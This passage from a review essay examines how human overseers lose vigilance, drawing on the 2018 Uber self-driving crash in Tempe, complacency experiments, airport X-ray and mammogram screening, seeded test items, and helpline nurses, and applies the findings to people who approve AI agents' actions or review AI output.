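Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers require breaks, share long or high-stakes tasks among several people, and rotate overseers between tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Employers could also plant known errors and give anyone who misses one a break, a different task or retraining. Developers could have users write down their own judgement before they see the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data for other purposes, such as performance reviews.

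They answer three objections, one of which is that the harm is modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan is under way, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The improvement between rounds in the silent-defect experiment slightly supports this objection, but it came after participants had seen which of their solutions failed, and a programmer who approves a bad command may never get that feedback.

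Another objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations can be wrong or create unwarranted trust, and that no interface removes the strain of a long session. The objection has more support than they concede, since Hossain and colleagues found that better information cut unsafe approvals by more than half. Even so, people with the best prompt approved about a quarter of unsafe requests in a session of only a dozen decisions.

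The last objection is that well-aligned models will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such models, that regulations require oversight now, and that models trained on people's preferences inherit those people's weaknesses.

The strongest objection comes from Anthropic's experiment, which found that an automated check catches far more than a person does when reviewing single commands. This objection doesn't assume that the agent is perfectly aligned. Money spent on keeping approvers alert might do more good if it were spent on improving the check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If Bainbridge was right, the more users have relied on auto mode, the less prepared they will be to do these reviews.

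## The test driver of a self-driving car in Tempe

The safety driver of a self-driving test car has to step in without a prompt. The car doesn't stop and wait for permission as a coding agent does, so the driver has only seconds to notice that it is about to make a mistake. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car from Uber's self-driving division, with a safety driver behind the wheel, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had video of the driver and the car's log for the whole trip. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is therefore an unusually detailed account of an overseer missing a failure.

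### The operator's job

Uber expected its "vehicle operators" to watch the road and the system, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. Operators also had to "tag" unusual events on a tablet. The operator in Tempe had held the job since June 2017 and had completed the same 11.2-mile loop 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber's fleet had driven that loop about 50,000 times.

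When she started her training, two people shared this work. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road while the other tagged events on a laptop. Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017, after the tablet had made tagging simpler. It told investigators that the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as GM's Cruise, used two operators.

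Uber banned phone use at the wheel and had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. They still identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. They retrained nine of them and dismissed the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash. She had no reprimands and had received a reward for her performance in late 2017, but this record meant little because supervisors so rarely checked.

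### Where she looked

The car was on public roads for about 39 minutes and moving for 31.5 of them. The operator spent 34 per cent of the moving time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first loop, along the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for three seconds or more.

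Records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the drive. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no such activity.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
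| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve, 243 feet from the point of impact | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, with no predicted movement | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent, but holds back braking | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holds back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

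The test driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

The software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Once it detected an emergency, it waited a second before acting, because Uber wanted to avoid braking for false alarms and expected the operator to take over. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving, because the two systems interfered. In Volvo's simulations, the factory-fitted system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement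 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

In signal detection terms, Uber had set a high criterion for the car's emergency braking and left the operator to handle the resulting misses. The operator therefore had to be watching when a miss occurred, and such misses were rare.

### The board's findings

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. It called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It also found that removing the second operator had given the remaining operator more to do and taken away a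 safeguard.

Investigators ruled out fatigue. The operator could have slept for seven hours the night before, and for more than twelve on each of two recent nights. The vigilance decrement is also a poor explanation, because the programme was already playing when the car reached the public road and the 26.5-second look came only about 15 minutes into the drive.

She had also responded quickly to an alert about 19 minutes before the crash, when the car signaled that it was disengaging. She took control within three seconds, tagged the event and switched the system back on ten seconds later. In the crash, the car gave her no useful warning, so she had to see the danger herself by watching the road.

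The operator may have learned over 73 loops that she could look away safely. But she may also have watched television from the start, in which case her behaviour was rule-breaking more than complacency. A comparison with her earlier trips could help settle this, but the published analysis of her glances covers only the fatal one. No one knows how many other operators looked away as often without hitting anyone, so we can't infer from the crash how much her behaviour raised the risk. Better software, the Volvo's brakes or an attentive operator might each have prevented the death, so it is hard to say how much the lack of any one contributed. Researchers have to vary the reliability of automation and hold everything else constant to see how it affects monitoring.

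### Experiments on complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh did this in two experiments with 40 people, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described in more detail what appears to be the first experiment.

In the 1992 account, 24 adults worked on a simple flight simulation with three tasks. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while the computer monitored four gauges for faults, which occurred 16 times every ten minutes. When the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

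For half the participants the computer's reliability never changed. It caught either 14 of the 16 faults (87.5 per cent) or 9 of them (56.25 per cent) in every block. For the others it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions.

The groups did not differ reliably in the first ten minutes, but in every later block the people whose automation alternated in reliability caught more of the computer's misses. Their detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. In the last 20 minutes the researchers turned the automation off without warning, and the constant group improved but did not catch up.

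When the computer's reliability was constant, people whose computer missed 7 faults in 16 were not detectably more watchful than those whose computer missed 2. This doesn't fit well with the common idea, which the NTSB repeated from other research, that complacency simply grows as a system gets better. However, both computers were far less reliable than a car that can complete dozens of loops without hitting anyone, and the subgroups were small. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to the driver's situation with automation that failed only once in a session. People were more likely to miss the failure late in the session than early.

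There are two reasons to be careful with the word "complacency" here. First, the researchers had told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks, though they also warned them that the automation was imperfect, so someone who seldom checked the gauges was partly following instructions. Both groups got the same instructions, so this doesn't explain the difference between them, but it may explain why the constant group did so badly. Second, when participants missed a fault, the computer corrected it after ten seconds without telling them, so those who checked too little had no reason to change.

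The second reason comes from the 1993 paper, in which Parasuraman and colleagues found that people whose only task was watching the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. The problem in these experiments was how people divided their attention between tasks. This fits Tempe fairly well, since Uber's operator had a small official second task, the tagging, and added a large unofficial one. The finding also gives some support to the old arrangement with a separate tagger, although participants had several failures to find every ten minutes, which gave them much more to keep them interested than a driver has on a familiar loop.

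### Two hours with four drones

Drone operators divide their attention for much longer. Researchers at the University of Central Florida and several other institutions had 131 students supervise four simulated drones for two hours. The students repeatedly had to count the green diamonds on an image and decide whether to authorise a strike. Automation recommended an answer each time, which the student accepted or changed. Before authorising a strike, the student had to check that the automation had marked enemy tanks and not the very similar friendly ones. The recommendations were right 86.7 per cent of the time for one group and 60 per cent for the other.

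Accuracy on the diamonds fluctuated but showed no lasting decline. On the tanks, accuracy in the group with the less reliable automation held steady for about 45 minutes, fell over the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes. At the lowest point, the drop from the first quarter-hour had an effect size of almost 2 (anything above 0.8 counts as large). The other group's accuracy also declined, but for a shorter time. Each quarter-hour contained only seven to nine images of each kind, so the exact shape of these curves is uncertain.

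The decline began later than in most laboratory vigilance tasks, perhaps because the students had several things to do. They probably recovered by trying harder, since they could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. A driver who can't see that the task is nearly over might not recover in the same way.

The researchers had expected tired people to rely more on the automation, but on the tank task the students accepted fewer of its recommendations as time passed. Given its accuracy, they agreed with it too often at first and too rarely by the end. The researchers suggest that evaluating each recommendation came to feel like an extra task, which tired students stopped doing. Fatigue and complacency can therefore have opposite effects. Whether they do may depend on what happens when the person does nothing. The students had to answer or let the image expire, but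 when a driver stops checking, the car keeps driving.

The students' engagement with the work fell sharply over the two hours and their accuracy on the tanks dropped, but their average distress did not change. Among students with the unreliable automation, the more distressed ones judged the tanks less accurately. Among those with the reliable automation, the more distressed ones judged them more accurately. In both groups, the more distressed students let more images expire without looking at them. The researchers measured distress after the session, so doing badly may have upset people, rather than the reverse. The result is a reason to look for strained operators when a job is demanding, but it doesn't establish that distress harms judgment in general.

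### Second operators, cameras and shorter stints

Uber stopped testing after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with two people in each car. The person in the driver's seat only watched the road, while the other tagged events and also kept watch. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and required a break after two hours. The old rules had allowed ten hours of driving a day and required a break only after four and a half hours.

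The hours rule would have made no difference in Tempe, where the operator had been on the road for 39 minutes. A second person in the car might have, if only by making it harder for the operator to watch television. Uber found 18 phone violations over a period that began with two operators per car and ended with one. Comparing the two arrangements would have been a rough test of whether a second person helps, but the published total does not separate them.

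The new camera system sounds a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor. If it had been in the Tempe car and had reacted after three seconds, the chime would have sounded about three seconds before impact. To stop in time, the operator had to be braking fully by about two seconds before impact, so she would have had about one second to look up, understand what she saw and hit the brake. The camera would have been far more useful 23 minutes earlier, when she looked away for 26.5 seconds and a supervisor could have called her in.

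Cameras of this kind measure gaze, so they are good at catching phone use, but a driver can face the road while thinking about something else. The NTSB did not establish whether the cameras keep a bored driver attentive. It concluded only that using the camera and the second operator "begins to address" the failures of oversight. Uber's later tests don't resolve the question either, because the company ran them on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, with better software and the Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

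Companies could also have people change places on a schedule, or hand the task back to them from time to time to keep them involved. The evidence for this is thin. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people alternate every ten minutes between doing a task by hand and supervising it. Their manual performance did not suffer when they took the task back, but each group had only six people. While supervising, they noticed between a quarter and a half of the small irregularities the researchers had planted. The experiment did not compare this with uninterrupted supervision, so it can't show whether alternating helped.

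The result on alternating reliability suggests a different remedy, making failures less predictable. A company could plant faults in a simulator or on a closed track, but never on a public road, and tell operators afterwards what they had missed.

### Remote staff of robotaxis and trucks

Many self-driving vehicles now have nobody in the driver's seat. Their companies instead employ remote assistants, who sit in an office and guide a vehicle when its software cannot determine how to proceed. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about these workers, including how long their shifts were and how the companies dealt with fatigue. May Mobility, Tesla and Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gave details.

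| Company | Working time | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week | Lunch and other breaks, away from the workstation |
| May Mobility | 6 hours 55 minutes of active work | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch |
| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of active work, for at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch |

Aurora has 12-hour night shifts and May Mobility gives a break every 75 minutes, a large difference for what is nominally the same job. None of the three companies said whether its staff make more mistakes late in a shift, so we can't tell from their answers whether Aurora's shifts are too long or May Mobility's breaks are more than the work requires.

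The companies try to prevent distraction. May Mobility keeps phones out of reach and blocks video streaming on workstations, Aurora restricts personal devices and irrelevant conversation, and Tesla uses software to detect inattention. Their policies on fatigue differ. At May Mobility, workers who report fatigue stop work and are not disciplined, and Aurora forbids retaliation for such reports. Tesla also lets people stop if they report symptoms, but says that drowsiness on the job can lead to dismissal. That may discourage operators from admitting that they have begun to struggle partway through a shift.

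It is harder to establish how busy these people are. Waymo (2026) had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. According to its letter to Markey, they answer individual requests, usually within seconds, rather than watching the cars continuously, and the car resolves most of its questions before they reply. Their work is therefore closer to approving an agent's actions than to sitting in a test car. But all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that figure, one assistant for 43 cars could mean long idle waits or a constant stream of requests, which pose different risks to attention.

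The companies also assured Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. His office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant had given the car incorrect information. The case shows that a remote worker's error can affect how a car drives, though nothing in the account suggests that the assistant was tired.

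Senator Edward J. Markey's questions did not cover the safety monitors who still ride in some vehicles, whose work is closest to the Tempe operator's. The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set rules on where remote staff work, their qualifications, communication delays and reporting. The measures his office listed do not include limits on working hours.

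## Airport and breast-screening staff who look for rare threats

Research on airport security and breast screening provides better evidence about long watches than the vehicle companies gave Senator Markey. Staff in both fields examine long series of images, very few of which show anything wrong. Researchers have varied the staff's breaks, the length of their watches and the order of their work, and counted what the staff found.

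### The 20-minute rule

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags for guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items, and send suspicious bags for a hand search. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) limits how long they may review images without a break. A person screening cabin baggage "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images", and afterwards "shall not review images for at least 10 minutes". The rule for checked baggage has the same wording and applies only while images arrive without interruption.

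At a checkpoint, screeners comply with the limit on continuous screening by rotating to another post, such as guiding passengers or searching bags. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, points out that rotation is harder when screeners work in a separate room. Airports are increasingly using such rooms, so they would like screeners to work longer sessions.

An airport security expert told Swiss researchers that the limit probably comes from the kind of laboratory vigilance research that Mackworth began, not from tests with X-ray images. The researchers then ran such tests themselves.

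### An hour of X-ray images

Buser's thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023) includes a 2020 experiment by Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger. Seventy-one professional screeners each inspected simulated cabin bags in two one-hour sessions, a few weeks apart. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked without breaks. Half the bags contained a gun, knife or bomb in one session, and one in eight did in the other.

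Neither group's hit rate fell reliably during the hour, and breaks made no measurable difference to detection. Sensitivity rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because the screeners were warming up.

The screeners' readiness to flag a bag did change. After the first 20 minutes, false alarms rose when half the bags contained a threat and fell when one in eight did. Tiredness can't easily explain shifts in opposite directions over the same hour. The screeners knew in advance how common threats would be, but adjusted fully only after seeing it for themselves.

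The experiment also showed a problem with d′, the usual index of sensitivity. It was higher when threats were rare, even though screeners spent less time on each image. The formula assumes that harmless and dangerous items vary equally in how suspicious they look, but dangerous bags seem to vary more. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger therefore relied on a version of the index that allows for unequal variation. Researchers who measure how well people review AI systems may need the same correction.

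In *Should Security Officers Be Limited to 20 Minutes of X-ray Image Screening?*, Sterchi (2023) found that screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress, but describes the increase as small. Their detection did not suffer, so the strain did not measurably harm their judgment as overseers. But the experiment lasted only two hours in total, nothing was at stake, and even the rarer threats were far more common than at an airport.

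### Four months at an airport

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, studied screeners working in a remote room at an international airport. They randomly assigned the screeners either to follow the 20-minute rule or to review images for up to 60 minutes, with the option to stop when they felt tired. Software inserted fictional threats into the images of passengers' bags to measure detection.

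| | Up to 60 minutes | 20-minute rule |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners analysed | 22 | 19 |
| Average session | 34.7 min | 20.8 min |
| Fictional threats detected | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for a search by hand | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Average time per image | 3.6 s | 3.8 s |

The two groups detected almost exactly the same share, but with so few people in each, the result is compatible with a true difference of about 4 percentage points in either direction.

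Among the screeners with longer sessions, the hit rate fell over time when images came at a fast pace but held steady at a low or average pace. At every pace, screeners worked faster and sent fewer bags for a search as the session went on, which suggests that they were saving effort by becoming less willing to flag bags. An earlier study at an Australian airport, by Meuter and Lacherez, also found a decline only at a fast pace. The size of that decline is unclear, because Buser and colleagues report a fall from 94 to 87 per cent after half an hour, whereas the 2020 paper put it at about two points.

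The longer sessions did not increase distress, and the screeners who worked them reported being more engaged than the others. They may have been helped by choosing when to stop and by knowing they were in the experimental group. Fifteen of them answered questions about the ideal session length. On average, they found it difficult to continue after 39 minutes and thought 32 minutes was about right.

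There is little evidence, then, that the 20-minute limit protects detection. Buser and colleagues suggest 30 to 40 minutes, first in remote screening rooms and later at checkpoints if further trials go well. That seems reasonable, but their screeners could stop when they were tired, so the results from the end of long sessions came partly from people who felt able to go on. Detection might be worse in a compulsory hour. Differences between screeners also explained more than five times as much of the variation in detection as all the measured working conditions together, including time and pace, which is a reason to spend money on selection and training before shortening everyone's sessions.

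### Two readers for every mammogram

In England's breast-screening programme, two specialists examine each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts). Both work through the mammograms in batches of a few dozen women, normally in the same order. If the specialists become less accurate during a batch, both will be least accurate on the same women's mammograms.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple remedy in which the second reader goes through the batch in the opposite order, so that the mammograms one reader sees near the end are near the beginning for the other. Their trial covered 46 screening centres, 360 readers and nearly 1.2 million women. Software assigned each batch at random to the same order or opposite orders.

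| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancers detected | 5,272 (0.88%) | 5,212 (0.87%) |
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Cases on which the readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

The difference in detection was 0.01 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.04. The researchers had designed the trial to detect an increase of 0.05 points, or one extra cancer per 2,000 women, so they can be fairly confident that the remedy does not increase detection by that much.

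The intervention probably failed because there was no decline in detection for it to offset. A first reader was about as likely to detect a cancer in the fortieth woman of a batch as in the first. The two readers also didn't disagree more often, as they would have if one had been catching what a tired colleague missed.

The short batches may also explain the result. Readers take only 20 to 30 minutes to finish a batch of 40, which may be too little time for their performance to decline, although in laboratory studies much of the decline has usually happened by then. Another possible explanation is that second readers could see the first reader's decision at 30 of the 46 centres, but the result was the same at the 16 centres where they couldn't. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also did not record how long readers had worked that day or what breaks they had taken, so the trial can't show how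 well the remedy would work for exhausted readers.

Readers did want to recall fewer women as a batch went on. The average fell from 6.4 per cent at the first position to 4.6 per cent at the fortieth, or 18 fewer women in every 1,000, with no detectable drop in the number of cancers found. Readers seem to have started out recalling women on very slight evidence, so when they became stricter they mostly avoided false alarms.

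### Sessions of up to 200 women

Many readers go through several batches of mammograms without stopping. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the trial's records to follow readers through as many as 200 women's mammograms after a break of at least 20 minutes. Reading 200 takes most of them more than two hours. Over that time, the share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66 to 3.24 per cent, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Cancer detection did not change significantly.

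That is not quite proof that it stayed the same. The team estimates that the odds of detecting a cancer are multiplied by 0.998 for every five women examined. Over 100 women, this compounds to

0.998²⁰ ≈ 0.96

or a fall of 4 per cent, and the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 11 per cent to a rise of about 2. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which the team contrasts with its own, found a 5 per cent fall in detected cancers over the first 100 cases. The two results may be much closer than the conclusions drawn from them. The Norwegian readers also made 19 per cent fewer false recalls. In absolute terms, they detected 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women and avoided 10 false recalls, or 50 for each cancer.

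Breaks partly undo this shift. In England, the recall rate started at about 4.7 per cent after a break of 20 minutes or more and at 5 per cent after a break of at least eight hours. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, had already found more recalls just after a break among seven readers at one centre. Breaks therefore take up time and also put more healthy women through the worry of further tests. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers decide how long to continue and when to rest.

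Studies of longer shifts give good reason not to extend the breast-screening result, which covers two hours of reading, to a whole working day. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Their first reports differed seriously from the final ones in 2 per cent of cases read in the last two hours of the shift, and in 1 per cent of those read earlier. A study of 2.9 million examinations also found that serious discrepancies were more common in long and busy shifts, especially towards the end. Both studies compare different cases read at different hours, so fatigue may not explain the whole difference.

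### Why people miss rare threats

People can keep a steady hit rate and still miss many targets, especially when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect.

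People can become more likely to miss rare targets without being tired. Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that when search after search turns up nothing, people give up sooner and demand more evidence before reporting a target, and they make fewer hits and fewer false alarms. Both adjustments save time and are nearly always right. In the hour-long airport experiment, the shift happened mainly in the first part of the session and then levelled off, which fits learning much better than exhaustion.

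Some of these misses are slips, in which people answer "nothing there" out of habit and realise too late. In simple displays, volunteers corrected many of these slips when they could take back their last answer. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found in 2009 that people searching simulated baggage still missed many rare targets with this option, so it is only a partial remedy.

How often each kind of threat appears matters, as well as how often threats appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players had less practice with the rarest items, which may account for part of the gap. By the same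 reasoning, a reviewer who finds abusive text every day could still miss a kind of dangerous output that turns up once a year.

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested a way to reduce misses of rare targets. They interrupted long runs of searches in which targets were rare with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback after each answer. When targets became rare again and the feedback stopped, people remained more willing to report a target. They found more targets but also raised more false alarms.

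### Fictional threats in real bags

Throughout the day, airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of 1 to 4 per cent of passengers' bags. If the screener flags the bag, the system tells them the threat was fictional, and they examine the bag again without it. If the screener lets the bag through, the system records a miss and tells them. Screeners therefore see more threats than passengers carry and get immediate feedback, and the system records their hit rate.

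At one European airport, screeners who scored better on fictional threats were also more likely to catch real prohibited items. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, compared four years of the airport's data, with 1.2 million seeded images and 728 screeners, with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to get real prohibited items through in their baggage.

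The scores nonetheless overstate the screeners' performance, since they caught 79 per cent of the items in covert tests and a larger share of the fictional ones. Screeners at one airport considered about a third of the fictional images unrealistic, and some may learn to recognise that an image has been inserted rather than recognise the weapon. Screeners who only ever see fictional threats may also relax when the system indicates that a suspicious bag does not contain a fictional one, though covert tests remind them that a threat can be real.

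Seeding also seems to help mainly with the kind of threat being seeded. In recent laboratory searches for two rare letters, planting one letter improved its detection in proportion to how often it appeared, with little sign of a general benefit. A company that seeds a review queue only with last year's failures probably won't make its reviewers much better at finding new kinds of failure.

### How many seeded tests are enough

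Suppose a reviewer's true hit rate is *p* and the employer plants *n* problems. The measured rate will fall within a certain margin of the true one 95 per cent of the time, and that margin is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With a true hit rate of 80 per cent and 100 seeds, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.078, or about 8 percentage points. A reviewer who really catches 80 per cent could easily score 73 or 87 per cent.

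| Seeds | 95% margin at a true hit rate of 80% |
|---|---|
| 25 | 16 points |
| 50 | 11 points |
| 100 | 8 points |
| 400 | 4 points |

Detecting fatigue takes more seeds because the employer has to compare two hit rates. If the hit rate falls from 80 per cent early in a watch to 70 per cent late in it, 100 seeds in each part give a margin of error of 12 percentage points on the difference, which is larger than the fall. The employer needs about 290 seeds in each part to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall.

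A reviewer who checks 500 items a day, 2 per cent of them seeded, sees ten seeded items a day. At that rate, it would take ten working days to see 100 and almost 12 weeks to see 580. A team of 20 would see 580 in three days. An employer can therefore learn quickly whether a team gets worse during a watch, but only slowly whether one person does. Anthropic's approval experiment gave each tester a single dangerous command, so it could measure the group's performance but not each individual's.

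Ranking people is even harder when they are all good. Buser and colleagues calculated how many seeds each screener needed for a given reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. They cite a reliability of 0.7 as enough for a rough first indication, but at least 0.8 as necessary when the score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining.

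| Reliability | Seeds needed in the first half-year | Seeds needed in the last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The numbers rose because hit rates rose over the four years, which left less room for screeners to differ. Screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the stored images. The researchers advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90 per cent.

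The airport's data also lacked a false-alarm rate, because the system counted every bag that screeners rejected, and many of those contained a minor but real violation, such as a large bottle of water. Buser and colleagues suggest planting complete images of bags, some of them known to be harmless. An AI company could do the same with whole conversations or agent sessions.

### Reviewers of AI output

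The airport and hospital results apply best to people who review stored AI output at their own pace, such as flagged conversations or generated images. Each item stays on the screen until they decide, so a moment's inattention delays them by a few seconds but doesn't make them miss the signal entirely. There is no good case for a universal 20-minute limit on this work. There is a better case for keeping the pace moderate, letting people stop when they tire, and planting known problems from the first hour, since rarity alone can make fresh reviewers miss problems. The safety driver of a test car is in a different position because a hazard may not stay in view until the driver notices it.

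Breast-screening readers also have advantages that many AI reviewers lack. They are accredited specialists who read at least 5,000 cases a year, take an annual test and discuss the cancers found between screenings. When they recall a woman, further tests show whether they were right. A reviewer of AI output may never learn whether a decision was right. Without that feedback, nothing in the work will correct a reviewer who gradually becomes less willing to flag things. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues warn against assuming that their result holds for other tasks, and expect it to apply best to self-paced work in radiology and pathology.

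The targets also differ. A biopsy can establish that a shadow was cancer, but two careful people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is manipulative. When the category is vague, rarity can lead people to flag more rather than less. In experiments that David Levari and colleagues published in 2018, people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals unethical. As clear examples became rarer, they began to count milder ones they had previously let pass. Cox compares this widening of the category with the prevalence effect and examines the role of feedback. An employer who has not settled what counts as a problem therefore can't predict whether reviewers will flag too little or too much when a model's problems are rare. Seeded tests would help the employer find out, but only if experts have first agreed on the right answer to each one.

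## Telephone nurses, crisis counsellors and police negotiators

Airport screeners and mammogram readers tended to flag less as they worked. Helpline nurses may instead judge more callers to need urgent care over time. They take one call after another, decide from a description of symptoms how soon each caller needs care, and record the decision. These records make helplines useful for studying decision fatigue, a drift towards easier or safer choices. Crisis counsellors and police negotiators also work through conversation, but under heavier emotional pressure.

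### Scottish nurses between breaks

Allan, Johnston and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, studied 150 nurses at NHS 24, Scotland's national medical helpline. They followed each nurse for two full shifts and analysed 3,948 incoming calls. They counted a decision as cautious if the nurse sent the caller to another health professional within 12 hours, which happened in 78 per cent of calls. This is the safest choice for the patient and also the easier one for the nurse, who can pass on the responsibility and doesn't have to explain self-care to the caller.

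The odds of a cautious referral rose by 5.5 per cent with each call since the nurse's last break, or by 20.5 per cent with each hour. Nurses worked for an average of 2.14 hours between breaks, over which the hourly increase compounds to

1.205^2.14 ≈ 1.49

or 49 per cent higher odds. That sounds dramatic, but in the researchers' model it means a rise from 75.4 to 82.0 per cent of calls, or about seven more referrals per 100 callers. The total number of calls and hours since the start of the shift made no detectable difference. Allan and colleagues concluded that frequent short breaks would do more for nurses' decisions than shorter shifts.

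The researchers had no data on what callers said, so they could not tell whether the extra referrals were unnecessary. A nurse who refers more people will probably refer some of them unnecessarily, but may also catch an emergency that a less tired colleague would have missed.

### A larger test in Sweden

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, looked for the same effect at 1177, the Swedish helpline. They explored older data first, then wrote down their predictions and statistical tests, and a journal accepted the plan before they had access to the new calls. This stopped them from choosing whichever pattern looked most like fatigue after seeing the results. The precaution matters because the theory could explain either shorter calls, if tired nurses ask fewer questions, or longer ones, if they think more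 slowly.

The new data covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, who used a five-point scale to rate how urgently callers needed care. Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings. They also predicted that tired nurses would more often choose the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint, because people who gather less information fall back on what they expect.

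Two comparisons tested both predictions. The first compared nurses finishing a morning shift with nurses starting an afternoon shift, who take calls from the same queue in the early afternoon. On average, the morning nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours and had handled about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had been at work for 36 minutes and had handled four. The second compared busy runs of at least five calls before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes.

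| Comparison | Prediction | Calls | Estimated effect (95% interval) | Evidence for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late in shift or early | Higher urgency | 9,648 | 0.05 standard deviations (−0.002 to 0.102) | 22 to 1 |
| Late in shift or early | Usual rating more often | 6,158 | Odds multiplied by 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 to 1 |
| Before break or after | Higher urgency | 3,794 | −0.04 standard deviations (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 to 1 |
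| Before break or after | Usual rating more often | 2,779 | Odds multiplied by 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 to 1 |

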